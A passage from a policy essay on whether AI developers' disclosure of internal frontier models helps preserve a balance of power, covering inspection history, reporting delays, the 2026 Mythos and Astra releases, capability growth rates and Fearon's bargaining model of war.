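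Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors sent after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. High-level American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. A company or country that refuses to let outsiders inspect its AI might likewise have a reason other than hiding a lead.

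An AI developer that resists disclosure might be hiding a weakness. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly to keep other countries from learning that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. A developer that was further behind than investors and rivals believed would also have reason to keep its test scores secret.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. To check that neither country was cheating, monitors might want to know how many chips each had, how busy those chips were, and how data moved between them. They could then work out how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which data centres did national security work, and how a laboratory organised its training. Even summary figures might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments.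 A rival could also store the figures and learn more from them later with better AI.

Technology that helps check compliance with an agreement can also help a country gain a military advantage, so better technology doesn't always make agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI.

Inspectors can sometimes verify compliance without learning secrets. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The two sides later agreed to more limited ones. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Daley discusses an equivalent for AI, in which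 chips use cryptography to prove how a company has used them without disclosing its training process. He considers it an open question whether such methods could withstand a hostile state.

Daley also thinks that a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to join such an agreement, because warning its rivals would weaken that advantage. If he is right, voluntary disclosure is least likely when it would do the most to preserve the balance of power. California and the EU can avoid this problem within their jurisdictions by requiring companies to report, but their laws don't require reports from a Chinese laboratory that stays out of their markets. American and European companies may therefore risk exposure without learning anything about such a rival in return.

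### What the remedies cost

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks of disclosure by publishing some facts later, publishing only summaries, or sharing details with a few trusted outsiders. They call the risk of increased racing "minimal" because disclosure also improves oversight. This seems to dismiss the risk too quickly, since they acknowledge elsewhere that a company might start racing if it noticed a rival suddenly putting more computing power into its own AI research. Oversight would help only if the overseers could slow the race down.

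Delaying public disclosure makes sense for facts that become less sensitive with time. Larkfield could tell auditors and regulators immediately that Heron 2 came from a new pretraining run and tell the public a little later. Even a few weeks can matter when rivals move as fast as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes. But any delay long enough to protect Larkfield's lead would also keep rivals from knowing that they had fallen behind.

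Summaries leave out details but not dates. Larkfield could say that it used "substantially more" of its computing power internally. This would protect its strategy, but rivals couldn't tell a modest shift from a dramatic one and might assume the worst, as the United States did about Khrushchev's missiles. A rough range, such as 60 to 70 per cent, would reveal only a little more and make rivals much less likely to assume the worst.

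Details that remain sensitive even in summary would go only to regulators, as California's and New York's internal-use summaries already do, or to evaluators who sign non-disclosure agreements. A government can use such a report to prepare its defences, but rivals who can't see it won't learn from it that they need to catch up, and the public can't object to what it doesn't know about. Of all the remedies, this one most reduces disclosure's benefit to the balance of power, because only a few officials or evaluators can then use the information to restrain the company.

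Mandatory disclosure also puts many developers' secrets in one place. Coe and Vaynman warn that an adversary may infiltrate even a neutral inspector, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A spy inside a regulator that received detailed reports could compare the best unreleased models of every leading developer, while each developer would know only its own.

Besides protecting secrets, confidentiality gives companies less reason to avoid looking for embarrassing results, because they can discuss them in private. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to publish whatever they find.

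The four disclosures they would put first are more encouraging for the balance of power. Three concern safety practices, but the fourth is the broad comparison of internal models with public ones, which would help most to reveal a hidden lead. They expect this comparison to carry little risk or burden, partly because Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies may already require the companies to explain such differences.

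## Whether those informed can respond in time

A report can reveal how far ahead a company's internal model is, but this helps the balance of power only if someone can act on the report before the lead becomes permanent. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model with alarming hacking skills before most people could use it. The dates in these two cases are some of the best evidence so far of how much warning outsiders get and what they do with it.

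### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training had pointed to very strong abilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure it wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report discussed no model more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6.

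The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, Fortune told Anthropic that draft web pages were in a data store that anyone could search. The company then confirmed that the model existed and that a few customers were already trying it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic announced the model twelve days later.

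| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes its test results and withholds the model from general release. US officials warn the heads of large banks. | 42 |
| 17 April | White House officials meet Anthropic's chief executive | 52 |
| May | British government testers publish results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same tests | 66 to 96 |
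| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on frontier models | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 | 105 |

The bank meeting is the clearest case of information producing a response. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives together at short notice to make sure that banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. They met on the day of the announcement, so the announcement probably didn't prompt the meeting. Anthropic had already discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials, and government organisations had tested the model, so a private warning seems to have been enough to prompt the meeting.

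Accounts differ on who kept the model off the market. Anthropic says it decided to withhold the model because of its test results, and that its safety policy didn't require it to. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". The drafts that leaked in March already described a cautious launch with a small group of users, which supports Anthropic's version.

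Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself in mid-April. By the end of the month it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). There may have been good security reasons for both positions. Still, after learning of a powerful model, the government tried to get more access for itself and keep the model from others, which isn't what supporters of a balance of power hope disclosure will lead to.

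Rivals seemed to catch up quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the same score for GPT-5.5.

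But AISI had by then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. People who compared GPT-5.5 with the first published results were therefore comparing it with a weaker model than the one in use. With only ten attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. However, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that the newer version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5.

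As with GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI had almost certainly started work on GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement can hardly explain how good the model was.

Software makers also found many more security flaws that spring. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Early access for defenders probably contributed, but Epoch AI points out that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spent on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software. The surge is therefore weak evidence of what a report can achieve without access or money.

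The US government took much longer to respond formally than to warn the banks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after the announcement. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over fears for American competitiveness, and it cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. The order, much like Anthropic's own programme, deals with hacking ability and early access for "trusted partners", so Mythos probably influenced it.

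Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary procedure for reviewing models. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the deadline. Two days later, Epoch AI was still discussing what would happen if such abilities became widely available, so the release probably didn't give everyone access to all of them.

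### GPT-6 Astra

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described Astra on Sunday 2 August, in a blog post about ten old mathematical problems the model had solved. Five days later, the company warned that Astra might have "critical" hacking ability. By OpenAI's definition, a model with this ability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

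In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. That disclosure was faster than any routine report required in California, New York or the EU. But the post doesn't give the date staff started using Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how long the model had existed before they heard about the danger.

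OpenAI then tightened its security. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter rules, and on 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, and on 3 September it began giving the model to a limited set of businesses. Outsiders had 27 days to respond between the warning and the launch, but only two after OpenAI reached that conclusion.

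The warning does not appear to have caused the pause in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face in July and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause after the attack and describes it as time to strengthen the company's training systems. Some restrictions began immediately after the attack, before the public had heard of Astra's hacking ability.

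The tests of Astra clearly led to one measure. Once OpenAI decided that the model might be critical, it started to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The company was responding to its own finding, not to the public disclosure of it. It would probably have done the same if it had kept the finding secret, because its safety policy called for stronger protection at that level. Publicity may have made it harder for OpenAI to back down, though there is no direct evidence of that.

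*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before the launch, under a voluntary agreement whose details aren't public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the partnership very good but declined to explain the process. Officials therefore had a chance to object, but the public doesn't know how long they had, what they tested, or whether they could have delayed the launch.

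The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking tasks, which reduced the danger from the launch but not OpenAI's lead. On 8 September the company revealed the stronger model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone who spent August preparing for Astra was therefore preparing for a model that, by early September, was no longer OpenAI's best.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

A delay matters more when models improve quickly. One common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. Using METR's data, AISI calculated that the length of software tasks the best models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) over a delay of *t* months.

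| Delay | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|
| Three months, the longest wait for a quarterly report | 1.68 times |
| Six weeks, the average wait if changes happen at random during a quarter | 1.30 times |
| Two weeks, the EU's deadline for notification | 1.08 times |
| Four business days, as Americans for Responsible Innovation propose | about 1.03 times |

If a company reported that its model could handle ten-hour tasks and an official read the report three months later, the company might by then have a model that could handle tasks of nearly 17 hours.

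The EU's two-week notice covers a model's training compute but not its capabilities, so officials could receive it on time and still not learn what the model can do until much later.

The doubling time is uncertain. For hacking tasks, AISI estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and the later estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any single model was left out. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates roughly seven months for software engineering in its report on automated AI research. With a seven-month doubling time, models would improve by a factor of 1.35 in three months instead of 1.68.

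AISI had only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure how strong the best models were. To compare models over time, AISI limited how much text a model could process per task, which understated what the models could do. AISI also warns that its curve describes past results and is not a forecast.

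The growth factor of 1.68 measures only how outdated an official's information could be. Even if task length were measured perfectly, it wouldn't be a measure of power, because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous or valuable. The factor also doesn't show how a lead is changing, because rivals may be improving just as fast.

### Comparing the delay with the lead

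Disclosure comes in time if the reporting delay plus the response time is shorter than the time the leading company needs to make its lead irreversible. The count starts when the company first has the new capability. A lead is irreversible once nobody else can catch up with the company or stop it.

The last of these times is the hardest to estimate. If all developers improve at the same rate, even a very slow response might come in time, but there could be much less time to respond if AI systems speed up AI research.

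In the toy model of accelerating growth, a lead can stay small for months and then grow very quickly. The leader again starts 10 per cent ahead, and the follower starts at a pace that would double its strength in four months if that pace stayed constant. After three months, the leader is only 23 per cent ahead. After 4.6 months it is 83 per cent ahead, and about two and a half weeks later it is eleven times as strong. A quarterly report could arrive when the lead still looked modest and only about two months remained to respond. An official who waited for proof of a dangerous lead would be assuming that real AI development does not follow such a curve.

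Response times differ even more than reporting times. The table compares three possible responses and assumes that an official with emergency powers ready to use needs one week. A government that still has to design a procedure needs 17 weeks, the time from the Mythos announcement to the deadline for the executive order's review framework. A rival that was on the trend needs about 30 weeks to make up the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview.

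| Who responds | Total with a three-month report | Total with a report in four business days |
|---|---|---|
| An official with emergency powers | 14 weeks | 2 weeks |
| A government that must design a procedure | 30 weeks | 18 weeks |
| A rival that has to catch up | 43 weeks | 31 weeks |

If the lead takes a year to become irreversible, the official, the government and the rival can all respond in time with either report. If it takes six months, the official can respond in time with either report, the government only with the faster one, and the rival with neither. If it takes three months, only the official can respond in time, and only with the faster report.

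Faster reporting would therefore be most useful where the recipient is already prepared. For a rival that needs seven months to catch up, getting the report twelve weeks sooner may not be enough. A government without a response procedure would gain more from designing one in advance than from hearing about the model a little earlier. Officials could also gain time by slowing the leader down, as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would allow.

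The executive order does badly on this test because its review takes place before a release. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which includes a policy memo on the order, explains that developers may have to decide whether to give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get a model. If a company keeps its best model for its own staff, that decision never arises, so reporting can be delayed indefinitely and the government can't respond in time.

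### What each recipient can do

Regulators have more legal powers than anyone else who might receive a report, but few of these powers apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Cal OES can read a summary but can't order a company to stop using a model. California's attorney general can sue, but a lawsuit may take years. The European Commission can demand information and impose fines, but ordering a recall from the European market wouldn't switch off a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

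American federal officials did most of their work on Mythos without any special powers. They could invite bankers to a meeting and pressure Anthropic because companies rarely want to refuse the government. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal analysis, says five bank chiefs attended the April briefing. Such a meeting takes almost no time to arrange and can help banks defend themselves, but it doesn't restrain the company that has the model.

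The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on the day Astra came out. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began earlier, over the company's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions, so the ban is poor evidence that officials were responding to the model's dangers. It does show that a government can use its power over a company for purposes other than addressing such dangers.

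Executive Order 14409 gives officials another way to favour some companies over others. FAS notes that the director of the National Security Agency helps write the secret tests and also decides which models they apply to. The government has not published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so it could in effect choose which firms get a commercial advantage. FAS proposes that independent research centres do the testing and that the government publish the criteria. Officials would still need their own expertise. IFP thinks policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast AI progress, and recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models.

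Rivals can lawfully respond by putting more money and computing power into their own models, hiring researchers, or bringing a launch forward. Stealing the leader's model is illegal, and they can't train on its answers if it has no outside users. How well they can respond depends mostly on what they already have. OpenAI could match some of Mythos Preview's results in May because it had GPT-5.5 nearly or completely ready. Astra's pretraining took more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas, so a small company couldn't have copied it even with a year's notice. Disclosure is most useful to the few rivals that are already close, so it may keep two or three companies level with each other without helping anyone else.

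The public can vote, protest, boycott a company's products, or press legislators to act. People can also install security updates sooner, which takes minutes and needs nobody's permission. But updates don't stop a company from using its model internally, and elections to Congress come only every two years. IFP also worries that politicians under public pressure might adopt poor policies, such as broad bans on new data centres. The main value of early information to the public may therefore be the time it gives people to work out which response would help.

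Among the public, the companies' own employees have the most direct influence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They already knew more about unreleased models than any report would have told the public. Yet they were asking for tools that didn't exist, which suggests that knowledge alone wasn't enough.

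Foreign governments can protect their own banks, support their own developers, restrict a company's access to their markets, or negotiate. Canada's central bank met the country's major banks about Mythos on 10 April, three days after the announcement, and the Bank of England was planning similar talks. The British government could also test the model, but only because Anthropic gave it access. None of these governments could order an American company to stop using a model in the United States. A hostile government could also turn to spying, sabotage or even military force. Most of these acts are unlawful, but a government that believes it is about to fall permanently behind may resort to them anyway.

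### When information can prevent a conflict

War is costly, so there should usually be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach it. One explanation is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate or hide it. Another is that the balance of strength is about to shift, and the side that is gaining can't credibly promise not to use its future advantage.

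In a simplified example, two states are competing for something worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total, and a fight would cost each of them 50. The stronger state would win 90 per cent of the time, but the weaker one thinks the odds are even. The weaker state therefore expects a fight to be worth 450 to it (half of 1,000, minus 50) and rejects any smaller offer. The stronger state expects to gain 850 by fighting (90 per cent of 1,000, minus 50), so it won't offer more than 150. They fight because their disagreement about their relative strength leaves no offer that both would accept.

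A credible report could prevent this. Once the weaker state knows it has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain just 50 by fighting, and both sides prefer any offer between 50 and 150 to fighting. The stronger state's own word isn't enough, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. This is a good reason to independently check what a company or country says about its best models.

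Now suppose both states know that the odds are even today, but that one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning after a year. The declining state still expects 450 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most all 100 for the first year. After that, the rising state can expect 760 from a fight over the remaining 900, so it will concede no more than 140. Waiting is therefore worth at most 240 to the declining state, so it fights, although both sides know everything relevant. Both would be better off splitting the total equally, at 500 each, but a year later the rising state could expect to gain by breaking that agreement.

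Further reports on each side's strength can't solve this problem, and they could create it. If the declining state hadn't known that the balance was about to shift, it might have accepted the equal split. News that a rival's AI now does most of its research could also create the problem, because it suggests that the rival's lead will grow. The time limit in the response test then becomes a reason to attack early. A report on current strength alone is less likely to provide that reason than a forecast of when the next, much stronger model will arrive.

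To avoid such a conflict, the leader would have to make a promise that others could rely on, such as to share access or slow its research. Disclosure could help others check whether it was keeping the promise. IFP wants governments and industry to develop technology for such checks now, and the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare for them. Courts can enforce some promises between companies in the same country, but no comparable court can force a powerful state to give up an advantage.

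Fearon's model exaggerates the danger in some ways. A state may not know whether an attack would stop a rival's AI programme, and a war between nuclear powers would cause losses far greater than 50 out of 1,000. If each side lost 300, the declining state in the example would expect only 200 from fighting now, and waiting could be worth more. Deniable sabotage with small losses fits the original numbers better than open war does. Canada and Britain responded to Mythos by talking to banks, but both are American allies, so their calm is weak evidence of what a hostile state would do if it expected to fall behind permanently.
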